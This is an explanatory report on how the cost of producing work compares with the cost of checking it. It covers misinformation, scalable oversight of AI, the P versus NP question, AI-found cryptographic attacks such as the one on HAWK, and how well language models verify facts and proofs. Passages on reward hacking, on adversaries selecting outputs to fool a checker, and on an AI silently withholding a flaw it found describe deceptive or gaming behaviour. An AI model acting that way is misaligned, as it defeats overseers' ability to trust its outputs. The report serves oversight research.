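# Generation Cost and Verification Cost in Information Misuse and AI Oversight

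## The costs being compared

Generation cost is what it takes to produce a piece of work, such as a news article, a computer program or a mathematical argument. Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether that work is true, safe or correct. Language models, which are AI systems that learn to write, translate and summarize from large amounts of text, can produce many kinds of work with very little time or money. Checking that work often takes as much effort as it did before, because a person still has to spend time on it. The gap between the two costs affects how much false or worthless material can circulate before anyone examines it, and whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

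Two common sayings about generation and verification seem to contradict each other. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This adage, now called Brandolini's law, was prompted by a political talk show and not based on any measurement. Cases that fit it are easy to find. For example, Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, spent three days checking a YouTube video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes.

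According to the other saying, checking an answer is easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, treats this as a principle that holds across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a shopper can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one. Leike concedes some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

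The apparent contradiction comes from using "producing" in two senses. The maker of the video only had to make something that sounded right, whereas the person solving the sudoku has to find the correct solution.

### Three costs

Comparing the sayings therefore requires three quantities. The *cost of a good output* is what it takes to produce one that meets the standard. The *cost of a passable output* is what it takes to produce one that only appears to meet the standard. The *cost of verification* is what it takes to decide, at a stated error rate, whether an output meets the standard.

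Suppose a company wants a report on the safety of a food additive (the prices here are invented). A toxicologist would charge $500 to research and write a sound one. For 1 cent, a language model will write a fluent one with no research behind it and references that look real. A second toxicologist would charge $50 to look up the references, redo the main calculation and decide whether the company can rely on the result. Checking a report therefore costs a tenth as much as producing a sound one, and 5,000 times as much as having a language model fake one.

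The difference in price between a good report and a passable fake also matters. If a fake had cost $400, few people would have faked a report to save $100. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. A plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labor, which acted as a rough filter, and peer review developed with that filter in place. AI has weakened the filter without reducing the work of review to match. Ma argues that better models do not remove the difficulty, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. Likewise, even if some model could write a sound additive report for 1 cent, the company would still have to pay $50 to learn whether the report it had received was sound.

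*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both costs for false or misleading news articles. Seven language models wrote the articles, and an AI agent with web search fact-checked them. An article cost 1.45 cents on average to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4, which is close to Brandolini's order of magnitude. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 across models, mostly because the cost of generating an article varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking one cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it. If generation keeps getting cheaper and checking does not, the ratio will rise. The agent spent about two-thirds of its budget on web searches at 2.5 cents each. A human fact-checker would cost far more, so the checking figures are best read as the price of an automated check only.

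### Why a price needs an error rate

A verifier can err by accepting a bad output (false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (false rejection). Accepting or rejecting every output unread takes no effort, so a verification cost means little unless the error rates are reported with it.

Suppose the $50 toxicologist wrongly accepts 5 percent of fake reports and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. If half of 10,000 incoming reports are sound, she accepts 4,750 sound reports and 250 fakes, so 5 percent of the reports she accepts are fake. If fakes then become so cheap to produce that only 100 of the 10,000 reports are sound, she accepts 95 sound reports and 495 fakes. Her accuracy and price haven't changed, but about 84 percent of the reports she accepts are now fake.

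A second reviewer with the same error rates could check the 590 accepted reports for another $29,500. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, this would reduce the number of accepted fakes from 495 to about 25 and wrongly reject about five sound reports. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems checking other AI systems may not meet this condition, because they share blind spots and so produce false confidence.

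Some checks also end without a verdict. The agent that Huang and colleagues used could search only public web pages, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. For those claims, the 18-cent check returned a finding of insufficient evidence.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment from Leike's time at the AI company OpenAI, in which people had at most 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. The judges became faster and more accurate when the model had been trained to write solutions that a smaller model could check. They became less accurate, and possibly slower, when training had rewarded only correct answers. Researchers should report time and accuracy together, because time alone would not have shown the changes in accuracy, and faster judgments do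 not make verification more efficient if more of them are wrong.

### Who pays in misuse

An attacker who floods a forum or a newspaper's inbox pays only to generate passable outputs, including the failed attempts, which are also cheap. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a study of synthetic media, describes how attackers can keep generating until an output "looks right" to the intended audience. The attacker can judge that at a glance, but readers, editors, platforms and fact-checkers have to establish whether the output is right, at their own expense. At the invented prices above, $100 buys an attacker 10,000 reports, and checking them all costs the recipients $500,000.

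The recipients may also pay for the same check more than once. Ma points out that an author bears the cost of constructing an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Ten readers who separately check the sound $500 report together spend as much as its author did. A single check costs less than producing good work, but the total cost of checking may not be lower unless the readers share what they find.

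Security researchers call this kind of comparison the *offense-defense balance*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the investment each side needs to prevail over the other, and traces the idea to military and strategic studies. In computer security, the balance inherently favors the attacker, because the defender has to look for every flaw and the attacker can use any that the defender misses.

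However, the 5,000-to-1 ratio in the example overstates the defender's burden, because nobody has to check every report that arrives. An editor can, with almost no effort, ignore unknown senders and rely on authors with a track record. This policy raises the rate of false rejection, which harms honest newcomers.

### Who pays in oversight

When a company develops an AI model, the model produces outputs and the company has to check them. The company usually pays for both and wants the outputs to be good, but checking them is difficult because the way such models learn requires many checks.

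Much of a model's later training uses *reinforcement learning*, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a method in which developers improve a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. Over many rounds, the model produces more of whatever earned a reward. A verifier determines which outputs are rewarded. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the verifier can be a program that compares answers or runs tests.

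No one can write such a program for qualities like helpfulness or tact, so developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the steps. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which outputs people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to score well with the reward model while keeping its behavior close to what it was before. This method is attractive partly because it saves money. Paying people to score 100,000 outputs at $50 each would cost $5 million. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments can score as many outputs as the developer likes, though it makes errors of its own.

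*Reward hacking* occurs when a model benefits from those errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as behavior that maximizes the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess and so may disable its own vision. In this report's terms, training has produced a passable output with a lower generation cost than a good one. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

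Amodei and colleagues used the same robot to illustrate *scalable oversight*. It should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray cellphone. Asking the office staff whether they had lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but nobody can ask them about every object on the floor. The problem was therefore how to get safe behavior when the true standard is too expensive to apply often. Newer definitions emphasize ability. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the term for the problem of how humans can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. This changes the cost comparison, because a larger budget would solve the 2016 problem, but a supervisor who cannot follow the work may still make too many errors however much is spent, unless some further aid makes the work easier to judge.

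Misuse and oversight can also overlap. A firm that deploys an AI system without checking its work saves the cost of verification and leaves other people to bear the consequences. Catalini and colleagues treat this as an externality, a cost that the party causing it does not pay. In their economic model, cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the need for human time puts a lower limit on the cost of verifying the result. The gap between the two costs makes it profitable for firms to deploy unchecked systems. The lower limit is an assumption of the model, and how far tools can reduce it is an empirical question whose answer varies with the kind of work.

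### The verifier's law

If training depends on a verifier, tasks that are easy to verify should be the easiest for AI to learn. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei stated as a rule that the ease of training an AI system for a task is proportional to the task's verifiability. He also predicted that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

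Verifiability here covers five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the verifier can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Speed and parallelism determine the verification cost. The error rate measures how closely the verdict tracks quality.

Wei's examples of tasks that are easy to check include sudokus, crosswords and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so the website is easy to check only if "working" is defined narrowly. Some other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's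 data-processing program can take as long as writing one.

At the far end, Wei places fact-checking an essay, with a reference to Brandolini, and testing a new diet. Anyone can propose in seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits them would take years. These examples change the comparison, though. Wei compares the effort of checking a sudoku with that of solving it correctly, but the effort of checking a diet with that of merely proposing one. Producing a diet that has been shown to work would take at least as much effort as the trial that showed it.

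Wei supports the law by observing that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The mechanism behind the law is more persuasive because fast, accurate checks allow many training steps, each of which provides a good deal of information about how to improve.

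A task's place on this scale can also change. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at once, and with a thorough set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but every check after that takes less work. Sometimes such preparation helps with only some of the answers. In Wei's example, the task is to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up.

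## Why checking can be easier or harder than producing

Computer science has a precise version of the saying that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose a couple wants to seat 100 wedding guests at three long tables, and some pairs of guests refuse to share a table. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign the guests to tables, far too many for any computer to try. Better methods solve many such puzzles, but every known method becomes impractically slow on some large ones. Checking a finished plan takes only a few minutes, because the couple only has to go through the list of pairs who refuse to share a table and see whether any sit together.

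If the question is whether a workable plan exists, the plan itself is a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes a "yes" answer quick to check. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have short certificates. *P* is the class of those that a computer can answer quickly without one. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

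This definition covers only "yes" answers. If no seating plan works, the couple may have no short way to prove it to the guests, because showing that one plan fails doesn't rule out the others.

People often cite the conjecture that P ≠ NP as a reason to think that checking is generally easier than producing. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this reasoning is partly circular. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture shows at most that some of those problems are harder to solve than to check. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because all of those problems might have been easy to solve as well.

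Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if the producer and the checker face the same yes-or-no question, checking cannot be harder than answering, because the checker can always answer the question from scratch. Checking can therefore be harder than producing only when the two face different problems.

### When the producer picks the problem

Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program called Oracle could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs Oracle on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if Oracle predicts that it will halt and halting if Oracle predicts that it will run forever.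 Oracle would be wrong about the second program, so no such Oracle can exist.

Even short programs can be hard to check. A ten-line program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and halt only if it finds one. Deciding whether it halts means settling the Goldbach conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the writer chooses one program and the checker has to be ready for any program. A checker who receives the one-line program can see at once that it halts. The writer of a longer program can make the check easy by stating a limit, such as "it halts within a million steps", which the checker can test by running the program for up to a million steps.

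Other participants gave examples with the same structure. Multiplying two primes is easy (89 × 97 = 8,633), even when they have hundreds of digits. Given only the product, a computer can quickly tell that it is not prime, but the usual way to learn whether it has exactly two prime factors is to find them, which can take years. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes, on September 3, 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The previous record, for RSA-250, was set in February 2020. Anyone who has the larger factor can confirm Lu's result with one division and two quick primality tests.

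A third example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Hashing a 60-digit prime takes a fraction of a second. Someone who sees only the string and wants to know whether it came from a 60-digit prime would have to hash an astronomical number of candidates. With the prime in hand, they need to hash only one. (The limit on length matters, because without it almost any string would be the hash of some prime.)

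In all three examples, the producer may know things the checker doesn't, and sharing them removes most of the difficulty of checking. A stranger who posts a program online has no duty to explain it, but a company that pays for a program can insist on an explanation.

### Refusing unclear work

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made a similar point in reply to Wentworth. He compared the halting example to a customer asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but checking whether a 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies takes very precise instruments. The customer can avoid needing them by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, an overseer who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose behavior is unclear.

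It is hard to verify that a stranger's web code is harmless, so many websites let users format their posts only with a small set of simple commands. Users lose some freedom this way, but the site avoids a difficult check.

This policy works as long as rejecting good work does little harm. The food company from the earlier example could refuse every safety report whose main calculation a toxicologist cannot redo in an hour. It would turn away some sound reports, but their authors could rewrite them. Some good work has no simple version, however. A journal that accepted only one-page proofs would make few mistakes, but it would also reject the proofs of most important theorems.

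Wentworth replied that an adversary searches for cases that fool the checker. A checker who sends back doubtful work will still pass bad work that looks sound. Suppose that one bad output in 1,000 looks clear enough to pass. A careless producer who submits ten bad outputs will almost certainly have all ten rejected. An adversary who can generate 10,000 bad drafts and predict the checker's reaction will find about ten that pass, and will submit only those. The checker's error rate on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how the checker will do against someone who selects outputs to fool it.

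Christiano observed that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He argued that if missing a problem carried the death penalty, almost no one would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if including an error carried the same penalty, no one would be competent to write papers either.

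That answer is fair, since a comparison of two costs has to hold the standard fixed, but it leaves open which standard an overseer needs. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI. This is plausible for fraud that someone has to repeat, because even a 10 percent chance of detection each time gives about a 65 percent chance of catching them within ten attempts. The same chance of detection is much less reassuring for a single act that does irreversible damage.

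### One flaw or none

Christiano had another answer to the problem of adversaries. It is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security problem, he wrote, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. An overseer can therefore pay someone else, or another model, to look for flaws and check only what they report. (Debate between AI systems, which a later section covers, relies on this idea.)

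One working attack proves that a program has a flaw, just as one workable plan in the seating puzzle proves that a plan exists. To show that there is no flaw, a reviewer has to rule out every place where one could be. Reading a 10,000-line program once, at a minute per line, takes about 167 hours. Some flaws arise only when two otherwise harmless lines interact, and the program has about 50 million pairs of lines. Confirming a reported flaw may take ten minutes, because the reviewer already knows where to look.

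Another participant doubted that this would give an overseer what they want. An AI can repeatedly find flaws for a programmer to fix, but confirming that each flaw existed doesn't show that the program is now safe.

A search that finds no flaw is some evidence that there is none. Suppose that half of all programs of some type contain a serious flaw, and that each review finds an existing flaw half the time. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a program that has passed five reviews has only about a 3 percent chance of still containing one. The calculation also assumes that reviewers report what they find. An AI system that noticed a flaw and kept quiet would give the overseer the same result as one that found nothing.

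Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to verify after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once shown it. Wentworth replied that even if hard-to-verify vulnerabilities were common, people would mostly fail to notice them because nobody could easily confirm them, so the lack of known cases was weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested juries as indirect evidence, because their unreliability implies that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has correctly identified a hole in the other's case. But a jury that understands every argument can still reach the wrong verdict if the evidence is incomplete or nobody makes the better argument.

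Christiano responded by proposing to measure the difficulty. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then 100, and see how common each is. In software they can also settle disputes by experiment, because someone can prove that a system is flawed by breaking into it, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. This is a good answer for flaws that someone can demonstrate, and several cryptography results from the summer of 2026 show how important that condition is.

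### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. They submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a candidate for a new standard.

NIST invites people to attack candidate signature schemes to find their weaknesses. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged cryptographers to try to break the schemes and to find errors in their security proofs. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was among the schemes listed in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 2026).

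On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a much faster attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. It cut the expected work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

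The attack is easy to confirm because a skeptic can generate a fresh key and run the code on it. The code takes a public key and works out a secret key that can sign messages in the owner's name. In the test described by The Hacker News (2026), the program signs a message with the recovered key and NIST's reference software checks the signature. A full run takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If a core costs 5 cents an hour to rent, a run costs about $18, compared with $100,000 for finding the attack.

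Running the attack confirms it only for HAWK-256, which the designers provided as a target and did not intend for use. For the larger versions, someone has to check a mathematical proof and an estimate of the computing required. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. HAWK was therefore "broken" in the sense that it was much weaker than its designers had thought.

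The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on July 29. They could have repaired it, for example by doubling its parameters, but The Hacker News reports that they thought this would make it uncompetitive. The withdrawal came a day after publication, but checking may have taken longer, since Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June.

The $100,000 also leaves out years of earlier work. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry could halve the scheme's security in bits, though this did not affect HAWK at the time. A year before anyone found a certificate of weakness, they had described what one would look like. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that finding the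 right direction is harder than taking the final step. A person reached similar results later in the same week.

Until the attack, the main evidence that HAWK lacked such a flaw was that capable people had looked for one and not found it. Cryptographers normally gain confidence in a scheme this way, but that confidence depends on the searchers' methods and weakens whenever a better method appears, whereas a working attack remains just as convincing.

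### Flaws that are hard to confirm

Anthropic published a second attack on the same day, against a weakened version of the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that has seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can carry it out because it would require the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Anthropic reports that the model took a week to find the method, and that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

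Checking took longer than finding, but it may not have cost more. The researchers spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, validating the method and preparing the paper. At an assumed $150 an hour, 400 hours would cost $60,000, compared with about $100,000 for the model's work. Specialists would probably have needed less time.

Some reported flaws are not real, and an overseer who relies on reports has to check those too. In June 2026, four cryptographers described an attack that would break HAWK far more thoroughly than Anthropic's did if four mathematical assumptions held. They had not yet tested the assumptions and did not claim that HAWK was broken. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes an attempt to implement the attack with AI assistance, which took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours.

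If the paper was right, the work required would grow roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the size would multiply the work by about eight. In Saarinen's experiments, a quantity related to that work rose from 242 to 87,330 when the size doubled, about 360-fold. Saarinen traced the discrepancy to the fourth assumption and published the objection ten days after the paper appeared. One of its authors later acknowledged that an assumption had failed. Two days of skilled work is a modest amount for settling an important question, but the workload would be heavy if hundreds of such claims arrived every week.

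Saarinen also discusses a possible way to decrypt messages protected by the Classic McEliece encryption scheme. By August 2026, nobody had settled whether it works. The researchers who proposed the method could not test it from start to finish, and Saarinen had found neither convincing evidence that it works against Classic McEliece nor clear evidence that it does not. This is close to what Christiano asked for, a reported weakness that experts cannot quickly confirm. But it can't count as an example until someone shows that the weakness is real, which supports Wentworth's point that such cases are hard to count.

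### The number of acceptable answers

Checking also becomes harder relative to producing when many different answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions with a single correct answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check someone else's by comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing. Someone who can only check answers may have to find the correct one by trying candidates one at a time, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

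Producing an acceptable answer gets easier as more answers become acceptable. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to define. If someone guesses at random, with repeats allowed, and checks each guess, the expected number of guesses is the number of possible answers divided by the number of acceptable ones. A four-digit lock with one working code therefore takes 10,000 guesses on average, while a faulty lock that opens for 2,500 codes takes four.

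This calculation shows that the advantage of checking shrinks, but not that producing becomes easier than checking, because the guesser has to check every guess. For producing to be easier, the producer needs a method that guarantees an acceptable result without a general check, such as multiplying two known primes or writing a program with no loops. Having many acceptable answers helps the producer, who can stick to the easy ones, while the checker must handle any answer submitted.

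Answers can be easy to check even when many are acceptable. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit is enough to identify them. Essays are harder to check because no comparably simple rule separates good ones from bad ones, and an answer key can list only a few of the good ones.

When a problem has only one correct answer, an answer key can greatly reduce the skill needed to check a solution. Chandak and colleagues had language models grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems and compared the grades with those of a reliable rule-based program. On their scale of agreement, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the correct answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the correct answers.

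### Conditions that make checking cheap

Few tasks meet all of these conditions, but each one lowers the cost of a check or the number of errors it makes:

- The producer supplies a certificate, such as the factors of a number or a working attack.
- The claim is that something exists, so that one example settles it.
- The checker can test the output by running it, at least on a small case.
- A simple rule or an answer key separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.
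- The checker can refuse unclear work without losing much of value.
- Nobody is selecting outputs for their ability to fool the checker.

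## How much better language models check than they answer

Someone who can't remember an actor's name will often recognize it in a list. Language models show a similar difference between how well they check answers and how well they produce them, called the *generation-verification gap*. Researchers have measured this gap on tasks ranging from trivia to olympiad proofs, and the results depend a good deal on how they score the checking.

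### Three kinds of gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort these gaps into three kinds. A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. For example, a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" A *computational* gap arises in problems like the wedding seating puzzle, where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between taste and talent. Many people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant, but few could write it. Similarly, language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own but can't match it.

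The gap between checking and answering is easiest to study on factual questions. Unlike matters of taste, these have right answers, and researchers can trace a fact to the sentences a model learned it from. Reasoning skill is harder to trace because it seems to draw on examples scattered throughout the training data.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognize round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Shown a valid trip and an invalid one for a new network, the model favored the valid one 99.3 percent of the time, but it could not generate a single valid trip. It was trained only to tell valid trips from invalid ones, so the result shows that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. It does not show how large the gap between checking and producing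 is in models trained to do both.

### Scoring that allows for guessing

A yes-or-no question is easier to guess than an open one, so comparing the two skills takes some care. Davidson and colleagues define generation accuracy as the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. Verification accuracy combines two rates, weighted by the share of proposed answers that are wrong, α:

verification accuracy = (1 − α) × (share of correct answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected)

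A model that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones can still score α by rejecting every answer, or 1 − α by accepting every answer. The corrected measure therefore subtracts the larger of these two scores.

Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right final score half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. If half the proposed scores are false, its verification accuracy is 84 percent, 34 points better than guessing. If only one in ten is false, its accuracy is 80.8 percent, which is worse than the 90 percent it would get by accepting everything. In a list of 100 such scores, it would catch about nine of the ten errors but also reject 18 correct scores.

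The same model is more useful for settling an argument. Suppose two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges each claim separately, it should accept only the right one about 70 percent of the time, only the wrong one 2.4 percent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. These figures come from multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the model's errors on the two claims are independent.

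### How models learn and lose facts

Outsiders rarely know how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used invented facts. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), with ten sentences stating each fact. They trained models of two sizes from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

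The models saw only these statements during training. The researchers then tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case a model had merely learned to answer yes whenever that name appeared.

In the first phase, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points a model verified well above chance while its generation accuracy was close to zero. Further training usually closed the gap, though it never fully closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The gap's opening and closing were not visible in the training loss, the error measure that developers normally watch.

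In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then leveled off. The plateau was higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. One plausible reason is that verifying a fact requires only a choice between "true" and "false", whereas producing one requires a sequence of words, any of which can be wrong.

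In the third phase, the researchers changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they often confirmed both the new one and the old one. The training text did not include any statement that the old answer was now false. News often omits this too, since an article about a new minister need not mention that the previous one has left. A model that checks facts from memory may therefore be especially likely to accept claims that used to be true.

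### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the share index to get the most coverage and the lottery the least. They made false statements by altering the true figures, for instance by changing a share price by up to 2 percent.

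Where coverage was thinnest, the models could neither produce nor verify the figures. With more coverage they could verify but not produce them, and with the most they could do both. Recent events were at a later stage in this progression than old ones. The models could not both produce and verify lottery numbers for any year. The researchers inferred coverage from the topic and date rather than measuring it, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented facts, but it supports the same conclusion.

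The table gives averages over the three topics, in percent. Within each family, the models run from largest to smallest.

| Model | Correct answers produced | Correct statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 |

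GPT 5.4 nano had the largest uncorrected gap because it produced no correct answers but judged 39 percent of statements correctly. Random guessing would have judged 50 percent correctly, so a model can have a large gap and still be useless as a verifier. Smaller models had larger gaps because their accuracy fell faster at answering than at checking.

Giving the models more time to reason did not help them produce facts, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance of correct statements rose from 71 to 91 percent, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54 to 43 percent.

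Adding a second model from another company only partly solves the problem. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17.2 percent of the time, 2.28 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Checking mathematical arguments

Checking a proof takes more judgments than checking a fact, because a proof can fail at any step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time, write solutions. Human experts then graded all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They failed 780 steps for containing a mistake, lacking sufficient justification or depending on an earlier mistake. The grading took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, whereas Gemini took up to 15 minutes to write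 one.

Each model also judged the steps of its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (its solve rate) with the share it judged as the experts did (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, and they conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

This comparison overstates how well the models verify. Suppose six of a solution's ten steps are correct. A model that approves every step agrees with the experts on six of them, so its verification rate is 60 percent, the same as its solve rate. If it catches one of the four errors and approves everything else, its verification rate rises to 70 percent, even though it missed three of the four errors. The finding therefore shows only that the models usually did better than they would have by approving every step.

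Balanced accuracy is more informative because it averages the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a verifier that approves every step scores only 50 percent. Over all the solutions, GPT-5 scored 86.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6. Llama 3.3 70B, one of 26 other verifiers in the study, scored 54.3. The weaker verifiers failed by approving almost everything. The published scores imply that Claude accepted nearly all the correct steps but rejected only about 44 percent of the wrong ones, and that Llama rejected about 10 percent of the wrong ones.

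When the models checked one another's work, all three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest solver. Gemini accepted 93 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85 percent of those in GPT-5's, which suggests some bias toward its own style. It also caught the fewest errors in its own work. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so part of the difficulty must come from the errors themselves.

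Language models sometimes fail to verify answers because of how researchers prompt them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10 percent less accurate than leading models at judging competition proofs, but up to 25 percent less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better instructions, the open model Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

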